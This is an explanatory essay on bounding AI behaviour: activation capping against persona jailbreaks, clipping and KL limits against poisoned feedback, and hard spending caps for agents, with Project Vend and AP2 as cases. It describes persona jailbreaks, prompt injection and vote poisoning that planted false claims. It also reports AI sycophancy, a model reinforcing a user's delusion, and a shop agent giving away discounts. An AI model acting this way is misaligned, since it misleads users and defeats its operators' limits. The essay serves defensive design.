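#### Finding the axis

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activations, which every layer reads and updates. Earlier research found that some traits, such as a tendency to flatter, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the trait.

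The researchers looked for a direction that corresponds to the assistant role in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and asked it 240 questions as each one. They used five versions of the instructions for each character, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Another language model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They also averaged the activations over answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's answers as itself minus the average for the fully played characters.

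Their tests suggest that this direction matters for safety. In 2,750 opening exchanges, Qwen answered a harmless question in character, then received one of 440 harmful requests. It rarely complied when its opening answer lay near the assistant end, and complied more often the further the answer lay from that end (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Models also moved away from the assistant end without an attacker, mainly in conversations about the user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature.

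#### The cap

Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *v* the axis. The projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far *h* lies along *v*. At each capped layer the method applies

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

If the projection is at least *τ*, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*, so the "cap" is a lower limit on the projection.

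In a toy case with two activations, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 3. For *h* = (1, 0.5), the projection is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The minimum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6), and *h* becomes (2.2, 2.1). Its projection is 1.32 + 1.68 = 3. For *h* = (5, 2.5) the projection is 5, and the formula leaves *h* alone. (The arithmetic only lands on *τ* if *v* has length 1, as it does here. A programmer has to scale the axis to that length first.)

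To choose *τ*, the researchers tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 sample answers. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. They report that the average ordinary answer lies at about the same point. This seems to fit their other results only if the percentiles count from the assistant end, because ordinary answers lie close to that end and few characters lie beyond them. The direction is worth checking before reusing the method, since the 25th percentile from the other end would be a much lower floor.

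The floor is so close to the model's usual value that the cap must also adjust many ordinary answers. It was therefore important to test whether the model remained as capable as before.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token.

#### The jailbreak test

The test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt told the model to play somebody who would comply with a harmful request, then made the request. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200. Without intervention, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models gave harmful answers to the same requests only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time when there was no persona.

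Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. To see whether it also made the models less capable, Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8k, 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that the cap might weaken such skills

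The chosen settings did not impair performance, and some settings slightly improved it.

The 60 per cent is a relative fall, so from starting rates like those above, about 26 to 35 per cent of the jailbreaks still work, many times the rate without a persona. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing scores on these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. More importantly for security, the jailbreaks came from an existing dataset, so nobody had written them to get around the cap.

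They also replayed several long conversations with the cap in place. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with increasingly delusional beliefs that he or she was a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With the cap, it answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. These are single examples, but the users had not tried to jailbreak the model, so a jailbreak filter might not have detected the problem.

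#### What remains free

The cap bounds activations along only one direction out of thousands, and only in some of the layers. In the toy case, it doesn't change the part of *h* at right angles to *v*. In Qwen, about ten more layers process the activations after the last capped layer. Harmful text therefore remains possible, and we have no calculation like the ones for the tank to determine how much. The cap is also part of the program that runs the model, so an attacker who replaces that program removes the cap.

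Distance from the assistant also doesn't reliably indicate harmfulness. In the tests, an angel character and a demon character were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model can presumably do harm even while fully in its assistant role, for instance by helping with a dangerous request that looks like an ordinary technical question.

The floor can have little effect even along its own direction, *v*. If *h* has a projection of 3 on *v* and a component of 100 at right angles to it, *h* passes the test. But Qwen and Llama rescale the activations before each layer uses them, so the part along *v* then counts for very little. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adapts the cap for another purpose and puts the floor on the cosine, which depends only on the angle between *h* and *v*. That would close this gap but leave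 the other directions unconstrained.

#### Replications and criticism

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, re-extracted the published axis of Qwen 3 32B using only 30 characters and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two runs of their procedure had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so the English axis replicates about as well as it could.

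The English axis does not carry over fully to other languages. In 30 of them, the similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and languages with less text on the web generally scored lower. The English floor transferred even less well. The model's average ordinary answer fell below it in all 30 languages, so a cap set for English would alter harmless conversations in all of them, most strongly in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues did not test how the cap affects the answers.

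Steering adds a fixed amount of the axis instead of setting a floor. In tests across nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful compliance with a well-known persona jailbreak from 51 to 23 per cent. The English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own, which suggests that recalibrating the floor for each language is more urgent than recalibrating the direction. Nobody had checked the machine translations of the prompts, so translation errors may explain some of the differences between languages.

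Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations of at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real coding session of 1,242 turns and, at various points in it, asked 23 models questions such as their favourite programming language. Seventeen answered noticeably less like a standard assistant than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The study assessed the style of the answers, not the activations or any harm, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it suggests that short conversations are a poor guide to long sessions.

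The axis also has little influence on some kinds of behaviour. In *Social Priors* (2026), steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis changed the amount of money it would send to others by at most 42 cents. According to the paper, movement along the axis shows that a model has left its default persona but not which persona it has adopted.

A cap of this kind can also only keep a model close to its default behaviour, including any faults in it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with people who answered requests for advice on Reddit. Between 91.3 and 99.8 per cent of the models' replies were supportive and reassuring, against 46.2 per cent of the human ones. A model held more tightly to that default is unlikely to be firm with someone who needs to be challenged. Intervening on the activations changed the mix of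 approaches but did not reliably improve the advice.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious doubt about validity in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They steered two of the same models with character directions from the published collection, such as Skeptic and Judge, to make them agree less with the user. As a control, they pushed the activations equally hard in ten random directions. The random pushes did almost nothing in Gemma. In Qwen they also reduced agreement, and their effects varied so much that those of the chosen characters were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The experiment measured flattery rather than jailbreaks, and a floor works differently from a constant push. But Qwen is one of the two models in the capping test. Repeating that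 test with floors along random directions, set to alter the activations equally strongly, would show how much of the 60 per cent depends on the Assistant Axis.

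## Limiting what feedback can do to a controller that learns

A controller with a capped output and limited sensitivity can still learn bad behaviour from false training feedback, even if every command stays within the limit. In the tank example, false scores can teach the controller to open the valve fully whenever the tank is nearly full, so that it chooses the worst permitted command by itself.

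In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated controllers in this way. They falsified only the rewards, the numerical scores from which a controller learns. They tried to make a legged robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill and a pendulum stop at 90 degrees instead of standing upright.

An attacker may have fewer rewards to falsify as the controller learns, because the attack changes only the rewards for actions the attacker doesn't want. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derived a test that predicts which tasks are vulnerable to this, and tried it on simplified models of the three tasks. The attack reached its goal in 97 to 100 per cent of the models predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of those predicted to be robust. In one version of the attack, the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones,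 so a check for impossible values would not detect them. The designer has to limit how much the feedback can change the controller.

### Bounded influence

Robust statistics is the study of calculations that a few wrong values cannot distort much. A calculation has bounded influence if one contributor can change the result only by a limited amount, whatever value that contributor submits. The ordinary mean lacks this property. If 1,000 honest people give a rating of 0 and 10 attackers each submit −1,000, the mean is −10,000/1,010, or about −9.9. If the program first clips every rating to the range from −1 to 1, the mean is −10/1,010, or about −0.0099, and it would be the same if each attacker submitted −1,000,000.

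If attackers supply a share *s* of the ratings and the program clips every rating to ±*c*, the attackers can move the mean by at most 2*cs*. The median (the middle rating) and the trimmed mean (the average after dropping a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings) resist this attack completely but have other weaknesses. The third column of the table shows a case without attackers, in which 600 people give +1 and 400 give −1.

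| Method | 1,000 honest ratings and 10 attackers | 600 pleased and 400 displeased | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.9 | 0.2 | One rating can move it any distance |
| Mean after clipping to ±1 | −0.0099 | 0.2 | A disaster counts no more than a nuisance |
| Median | 0 | 1 | It can ignore a large minority |
| Trimmed mean, without the 10 highest and 10 lowest | 0 | 0.204 | It fails if there are more attackers than expected |

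With 20 attackers, the trimmed mean would be −10, while the clipped mean would only double, to about −0.02. Clipping is therefore safer when the number of attackers is unknown. The median does not reflect a minority's ratings, which is a serious fault if the 400 displeased people are the ones whose cellars flooded.

Clipping works only if the program does it before averaging. Clipping the finished mean of −9.9 gives −1, the lowest value the attackers could get. The clipping range also has to be fixed in advance. If the program instead sets it to the mean of the ratings plus or minus one standard deviation, the 10 attackers widen it to about −109 to 89, and the clipped mean is −1.08. More extreme ratings would widen the range further, so the attackers' influence is no longer bounded.

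All of these methods count ratings, so an attacker with 10,000 accounts defeats them. The operator has to cap how much each person can contribute, which requires a way to tell people apart.

### Capping the reward

Developers of language models often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to get high rewards from it. The language model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. This can happen without an attacker, but a cap on the reward limits its effect just as it limits the effect of false ratings.

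Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several caps on Gemma2-2B, a small language model. Their own method computes

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*₀))),

where *r* is the reward model's score for the new answer and *r*₀ its score for an answer from the language model before this training. If the scores are equal, the reward is 0.5. If the new answer scores 5 points more, the reward is 0.993, and with 10 points more it is 0.99995. The reward therefore rises quickly at first, but there is almost nothing to gain from an extreme score.

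Another language model compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before training. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no change. The rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
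| Saturating formula above | 70.8% |

The clipped version may have failed because its range moves with the data, as in the rating example, but Fu and colleagues did not test this. The rescaled version also depends on past scores, but its result stays roughly between 0 and 1.

How much the saturating reward helps depends on the model. In tests on another dataset, training with the unchanged score also collapsed in two larger models, but not in Qwen3-4B-Base, where the saturating reward made little difference. The study had no attacker, so it shows that a bounded reward can prevent a runaway, but not how well it resists deliberately falsified feedback.

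### The weight of a signal

Bounding each rating is not enough if the ratings together have too much weight. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. There was no attack, but the company's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to memory and data freshness may also have contributed.

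A thumb can only point up or down, so each vote already had bounded influence. The trouble is that users' votes can lean the same way, towards agreeable answers, and no method of averaging removes a tendency that most contributors share. But a cap on the total weight of the votes can contain it. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 from users and 0.7 from the primary signal, and a flattering one earns 0.9 and 0.4. If the votes make up 10 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.69 to 0.45. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.64. The order changes at 50 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give its real weights.)

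The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. A small group of users had tried the model and liked it, and most automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

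Other companies' users may vote in a similar way. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users of Anthropic's Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

### Capping each update

A network learns by adjusting its weights, and the gradient is the list of adjustments computed from a piece of feedback. Norm clipping limits the gradient's length as a vector. If the gradient *g* is longer than a limit *C*, the program multiplies it by *C*/|*g*|, which reduces its length to *C* without changing its direction. With *C* = 5, the gradient (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4).

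As with ratings, the program has to clip each person's contribution before averaging. Suppose 1,000 honest contributors each call for (1, 0), one attacker calls for (0, 1,000,000), and *C* = 1. If the program clips only the average, the result is about (0.001, 1), so the attacker almost entirely determines its direction. If it clips each contribution first, the average is about (0.999, 0.001).

A cap on the whole update prevents violent changes. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) simulated a joint that stiffens as it bends, such as one in a wearable robot. A conventional controller kept the joint roughly on course, while a small network added corrections and learned at every step, with gradients clipped to a length of 0.5. The average squared tracking error was 0.20 with the conventional controller alone and 0.0044 with the clipped network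 added. With a learning rate of 0.50 and no clipping, the network overreacted to momentary errors, the joint chattered, and the error rose to 19.3.

This network went wrong without an attacker, just as networks do when they adapt wrongly to a saturated actuator. The figures are averages over 36 of 100 runs, because in the other 64 the system diverged when the network stopped learning after its initial training. Lippi labels the failed version as having an unstable learning rate but does not give the successful version's rate, so the experiment does not separate the effect of removing the clipping from the effect of learning faster.

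#### Removing the most dangerous feedback

A designer can also discard the feedback that could do the most harm if it were false. Yang, Xu and Lai do this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) for training on pairs of answers, each with a label marking the better one, where an attacker swaps up to *K* labels. In the simple type of model they analyse, swapping a pair's label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, which the designer can calculate in advance without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the *K* pairs for which this change would be largest.

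The experiments used 160,000 training pairs with 30 per cent of the labels swapped, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The distance between the resulting model and one trained on the true labels was measured by the KL divergence (defined below). When the attacker swapped the pairs with the largest effect, which are the pairs that trimming removes, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker instead chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target, trimming reduced it only from 0.130 to 0.118.

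The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates *K*. Overestimating *K* discards honest feedback, and when there are fewer false labels, this loss can outweigh the benefit.

### Capping the step of the policy

The same change in the weights can alter a controller's behaviour a little or a great deal, so some methods limit the change in behaviour directly. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions, expressed as a probability for each action in each situation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, compares the new probability of an action with the old one. If *ρ* is the new probability divided by the old, and *A* measures how much better the action turned out than expected, PPO maximises the average of

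min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*).

With *ε* = 0.2, the value Fu and colleagues used, raising the probability of a good action from 0.10 improves this quantity only up to 0.12. Even a false reward of a million gives no incentive to go beyond 0.12 in that round.

This makes larger steps pointless without forbidding them. Many weights affect several actions at once, so adjusting one action's probability can push another's past its range. The limit also resets every round, because it is measured from the previous round's probability. An action with a probability of 0.1 per cent can grow by a fifth each round and pass 50 per cent after 35 rounds. The failed training run with the unchanged score had this cap, clipped gradients and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its win rate still fell to 0.1 per cent.

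### Capping the distance from a reference

A limit on the total change needs a fixed point from which to measure. The reference policy is usually the controller as it was after its last thorough test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a new policy *P* has moved from the reference *Q*:

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all actions *x*. It is zero if the policies are the same. If the reference takes a certain action 10 per cent of the time and the new policy takes it 20 per cent of the time, with one alternative in each case, the divergence is 0.2 · ln 2 + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044.

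If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the expected reward under *P* differs from that under *Q* by at most

*R* · √(KL/2).

The proof has three steps.

- Collect all actions that *P* takes more often than *Q*. Let *p* be their total probability under *P* and *q* their total under *Q*. The new policy gains the most if all of these actions earn *R* and all others earn 0, so the gain is at most *R* · (*p* − *q*). The same bound holds for a loss.
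- Treat these actions as one action and the rest as another. Merging actions can only hide differences, so the divergence between the merged policies, *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), is at most KL.
- Subtract 2(*p* − *q*)² from this expression and regard the result as a function of *p*. At *p* = *q* the function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 4, which is never negative because *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 1/4. The function is therefore never below zero, so 2(*p* − *q*)² is at most KL, and *p* − *q* is at most √(KL/2).

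With *R* = 1 and KL = 0.02, the expected reward can change by at most 0.1. The "reward" can be any quantity between 0 and *R*, including a measure of harm not used in training. If the reference takes a harmful action 1 per cent of the time, the new policy therefore takes it at most 11 per cent of the time, whatever the feedback. Using the expression in the second step directly gives a much tighter limit for rare actions, about 3.6 per cent in this example.

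The formula gives no guarantee once the KL divergence reaches 2, because the permitted change is then the whole range. Divergence also adds up over a sequence of actions. If a controller diverges by 0.02 on each of 100 actions, the total reaches 2, so the designer has to cap the total for the whole sequence.

#### Heavy-tailed rewards

The bound contains *R*, so it gives no protection if rewards are unlimited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can then fail completely. If rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, then any KL limit above zero, however small, permits a policy with arbitrarily high expected reward.

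Suppose that under the reference policy, rewards above *t* occur with probability 1/*t*². A new policy raises that probability to 100/*t*, which increases the expected reward by at least roughly 100. Its divergence from the reference is only about 0.0017 for *t* = 1 million and about 0.0000024 for *t* = 1 billion. As *t* grows, the extreme rewards become so rare that the policies hardly differ, but each reward is so large that the average stays high. If these extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, the new policy may be no more useful than the reference.

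With rewards capped at *R*, an event with probability 100/*t* can add at most *R* · 100/*t* to the expected reward, which approaches zero as *t* grows. Kwa and colleagues point out that the cap has to apply to each reward. Squashing only the expected reward does not prevent the failure, just as clipping the final mean did not stop the 10 attackers.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text that a language model would almost never write. But an attacker who can submit unlimited ratings can create the extreme values that these models lacked.

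Most training methods subtract a penalty, *β* · KL, from the reward instead of enforcing a limit. With rewards between 0 and *R*, the best policy under this penalty has a divergence of at most *R*/*β*, because beyond that the penalty would exceed the maximum reward. The penalty of 0.005 in the Gemma2-2B experiment allows a divergence of 200, which is far too large for the formula to guarantee anything. The saturating reward's success there is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the bound.

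### False votes on rare subjects

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what ordinary users could do by voting on a language model's answers. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote, but could not edit the answers or reach the training program. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 votes, 10 per cent of them malicious, using a method that measures changes relative to a reference model. The rate at which the model chose a false claim about an imaginary creature in multiple-choice questions rose from 5 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent. Its score on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same.

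Honest votes diluted the attack very little. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without an attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, and the honest votes are mostly about other things and do not counteract them. The attackers are 1 per cent of all voters but nearly all of those who vote on that subject, so a bound based on their overall share is misleading.

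An average KL limit has the same gap. Raising the probability of a false answer from 5 to 65 per cent produces a divergence of about 1.3 on that question. If the question makes up one in 1,000 prompts, it adds only 0.0013 to the average. To prevent this, the operator has to apply the limit to each prompt separately, but can check it only on prompts someone has thought of.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000, the model repeated the false claims in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60 per cent of answers after the ordinary attack with 200 malicious votes. When the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers instead of single votes, the figures for the false claims were about 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in free answers. The researchers still describe the effects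 as comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity.

### Small steps that add up

Attackers who cannot make a large change at once can make many small ones. *The Like Trap* (2026) tested this kind of attack on AI agents that like posts in a recommendation system. The poisoned posts came in five stages. During the first 100 rounds, the agents liked many posts from the first two stages. Posts from the fifth stage appeared mainly after that.

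Whether small steps can accumulate depends on the reference policy from which each change is measured. Suppose each round of training may move the policy by a divergence of at most 0.02, and the original policy takes a harmful action 1 per cent of the time. If the operators measure each round's change from the previous round, an attacker who uses the whole allowance raises the probability of a harmful action to 3.6 per cent after one round, 21 per cent after four, 59 per cent after eight and 92 per cent after twelve. If they always measure from the original policy, the probability never exceeds 3.6 per cent. The first case resembles the tank in which deviations never fade, where no constant size limit was enough.

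Pulling the weights back towards a fixed point also stops the accumulation. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights of a model trained with their method never move further than *Δ*/*μ* from those of a model trained on true labels, however long the training lasts. *Δ* is the most that the remaining false labels and the trimming can distort a single gradient, and *μ* measures how strongly training pulls the weights back. With a learning rate *η*, each step adds at most *ηΔ* to the deviation and leaves a share 1 − *ημ* of what was there before, so this is the tank's limit *U*/(1 − *a*) with *U* = *ηΔ* and *a* = 1 − *ημ*. A penalty for distance from a reference strengthens the pull, but it also limits what the model can learn from honest feedback. The proof assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region, and *μ* can be so small that the limit is of little use.

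Another option is a total budget. The training program adds up √(KL/2) over all rounds, measuring each round from the one before, and stops learning when the sum reaches 0.1. With *R* = 1, the expected reward then cannot differ from its original value by more than 0.1. Learning from honest feedback also uses up this budget, even if the controller later returns to where it began, whereas measuring from a fixed reference would allow the controller to move back and forth indefinitely.

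A controller that has to adapt to a changed system will eventually reach its limit, and the operators will want to adopt the current policy as the new reference. If they do this automatically, any changes an attacker has made to the policy become part of the reference. They should first test the policy with evidence that did not come from the people whose feedback trained it.

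## Capping the spending and actions of software agents

A language model becomes a software agent when a program carries out commands the model writes, such as to pay an invoice, send an email or change a customer's record. The payment service, the mail server and the database are then its actuators. None has a natural maximum, as a valve does, so the operator has to decide what to count and where.

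| Quantity | Example of a cap | Where to enforce it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1,000 of refunds a day | Payment service | Counting payments but not their amounts |
| Calls to a tool | 200 an hour | Gateway that forwards the calls | Counting a bundle of actions as one call |
| Recipients | 50 a day | Mail server | Counting messages, when one message can go to a list of 10,000 people |
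| Records changed | 100 a day | Database | Counting commands, when one command can change every record |
| Running time | 30 minutes per task | System that starts and stops the agent | Letting the agent start a second one that keeps running |

### Why a prompt cannot enforce a cap

An operator could write "never refund more than $50" into the prompt, the instructions given to the model before it starts work. The model will usually follow this rule, but it receives the rule as text, just as it receives a customer's message claiming that the limit is now $5,000. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for an attack that plants instructions in text that a model reads.

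Anthropic's security report *How we contain Claude across products* explains that prompts and training shape only what a model tends to do. In one benchmark, single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6 per cent of the time. A payment service that rejects refunds above $50 will reject them however many times an attacker tries.

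A limit built into the refund tool works only if the agent has no other way to issue payments. If the agent's program holds the company's full payment key, injected instructions can make it bypass the limit by calling the payment service directly. The operator should instead give it a credential (a digital key) that permits only refunds within the limit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, applies the same principle to the user's files and accounts. The user's own credentials stay outside the virtual machine that runs the agent's code, and the machine receives a temporary token with reduced rights. The operator also has to prevent the agent from altering the record of past refunds, since it could otherwise reset the total and exceed the cap.

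### Splitting and multiplication

Suppose a shop's support agent can refund at most $50 at a time. An attacker who wants $400 can ask for eight refunds of $50, and with no other cap, can keep going to $4,000 or more. Splitting a large refund this way also gets around a rule that a person must approve every refund above $50.

A second cap, of 20 refunds a day, limits the loss to 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day. But if the shop runs thirty agents and each has its own caps, the limit is $30,000 a day. A message that deceives one agent will probably deceive others that run on the same model, so the attacker may not need thirty different tricks. If an agent can start new agents, each with a fresh allowance, the total has no limit.

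The budget should therefore belong to the shop's account. With one shared budget of $1,000 a day, the shop loses at most $1,000 a day however many agents the attacker controls. (If nobody notices for a week, that is still $7,000.) Three details can spoil a shared budget:

- The payment service has to check the budget and deduct the refund in a single step. Suppose the agents have spent $950 and all thirty request another $50 at the same moment. If the service compares every request with the $950 before it records any of them, it approves them all, and the total reaches $2,450.
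- One corrupted agent can use up the whole budget in the morning and leave nothing for honest customers. A smaller cap for each agent inside the shared budget, say $100, prevents this.
- A budget that resets at midnight allows $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A token bucket that holds $1,000 and refills over a day also allows up to $2,000 in 24 hours. To avoid this, the service can add up the refunds of the previous 24 hours each time.

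### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Customers talked the agent into giving them many discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It also sold tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, without checking what they cost.

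Suppose the checkout had refused any price that was below the item's cost after all discounts.

| Loss | Effect of the price floor |
|---|---|
| Metal cubes priced below cost | Prevents the sale at a loss |
| Free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube | Prevents them at the checkout, but not if the agent tells a customer to take something from the fridge |
| Discount codes | Prevents only discounts that take the price below cost |
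| Buying many cubes, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value | Does not prevent the purchase, and the shop may be left with cubes that nobody wants at the higher price |
| Telling customers to pay into an account that the agent had invented | No effect |
| Not taking up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online | No effect |

Anthropic did not test a price floor, so these answers are based on its descriptions of the losses. A cap on purchases would have limited the spending on cubes, and a payment page with a fixed account would have prevented the use of the invented one. No cap could have made the agent accept the $100. The price floor would need a cost record that the agent can't edit, because otherwise a customer could persuade the agent to enter a cost of zero.

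In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost and gave it another AI agent as a manager. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), reproduces a message in which the manager forbids prices "under 50% margin" and requires its own approval for all financial decisions. These rules were again written instructions, and Anthropic describes nothing in the checkout that enforced them.

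After the manager agent was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model.

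The shop needed a single budget from which the payment system deducted every discount, refund, credit and gift. A price floor would not have stopped the refunds, because the original sales could all have been at full price. Separate caps would have let customers move to another kind of concession after reaching the limit on one.

The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of the manager. Better tools, new procedures and stronger prompts helped, but the employees had also begun to tire of haggling, so the results don't show how well the prompts would work against a determined attacker.

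Anthropic limited purchases outside the model by giving the agent no means of paying, so it had to ask a person each time. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually stopped with more forceful prompts. A cap on messages per hour, also enforced outside the model, would have ended these chats without anyone having to foresee their subject.

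### Signed spending limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard that lets agents buy things within limits the user has signed, in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

A purchase in the user's absence goes through four steps:

1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a digital document that lists the limits. The documentation's example allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant within one hour.
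2. The user reads the limits on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandate, so that nobody can alter the limits unnoticed. No language model may run this part.
3. The agent finds the goods, in this example a pair of trainers for $199, and signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase.
4. The provider of the payment details, such as a digital wallet, compares the purchase with the limits, and so does the card network if one takes part. The merchant checks that the goods are the ones the user authorised, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this purchase.

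AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the size of each payment, the total spent, and the number and frequency of payments, as well as a list of permitted payees. To enforce the limit on total spending, the checker adds each new payment to the amount already spent under the mandate.

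If a purchase exceeds a limit, the payment fails and the agent receives an error receipt. Saturation would instead reduce the payment to the limit, which would be useless here because $200 does not buy a $250 item. Depending on the error, the merchant or the wallet can ask the user to approve the purchase directly. A checker must also reject any mandate containing a type of limit it does not recognise, so that an outdated wallet cannot ignore a new type of limit.

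The design puts the limit in the right place, but version 0.2 has several gaps.

- The agent drafts the limits, and the user has to notice if they are too high or missing. People may not read them carefully. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests.
- A corrupted agent could sign several purchases under one mandate before any receipt comes back. Five purchases of $199 would cost $995 under a limit of $200. The documentation forbids this, but it addresses the ban to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model itself. That is probably a slip, since another passage recommends deterministic code for the job. Wallets, networks and processors *may* reject overlapping purchases but do not have to. A mandate with a total budget is safer because the checker must then keep a running sum.
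- Each budget covers only one mandate. A user who signs five mandates for $200 has authorised $1,000.
- The units are unclear. The maximum for one payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but the example gives 100.50. For the total budget, the specification states no unit. A wallet that reads cents as dollars would allow a hundred times too much.

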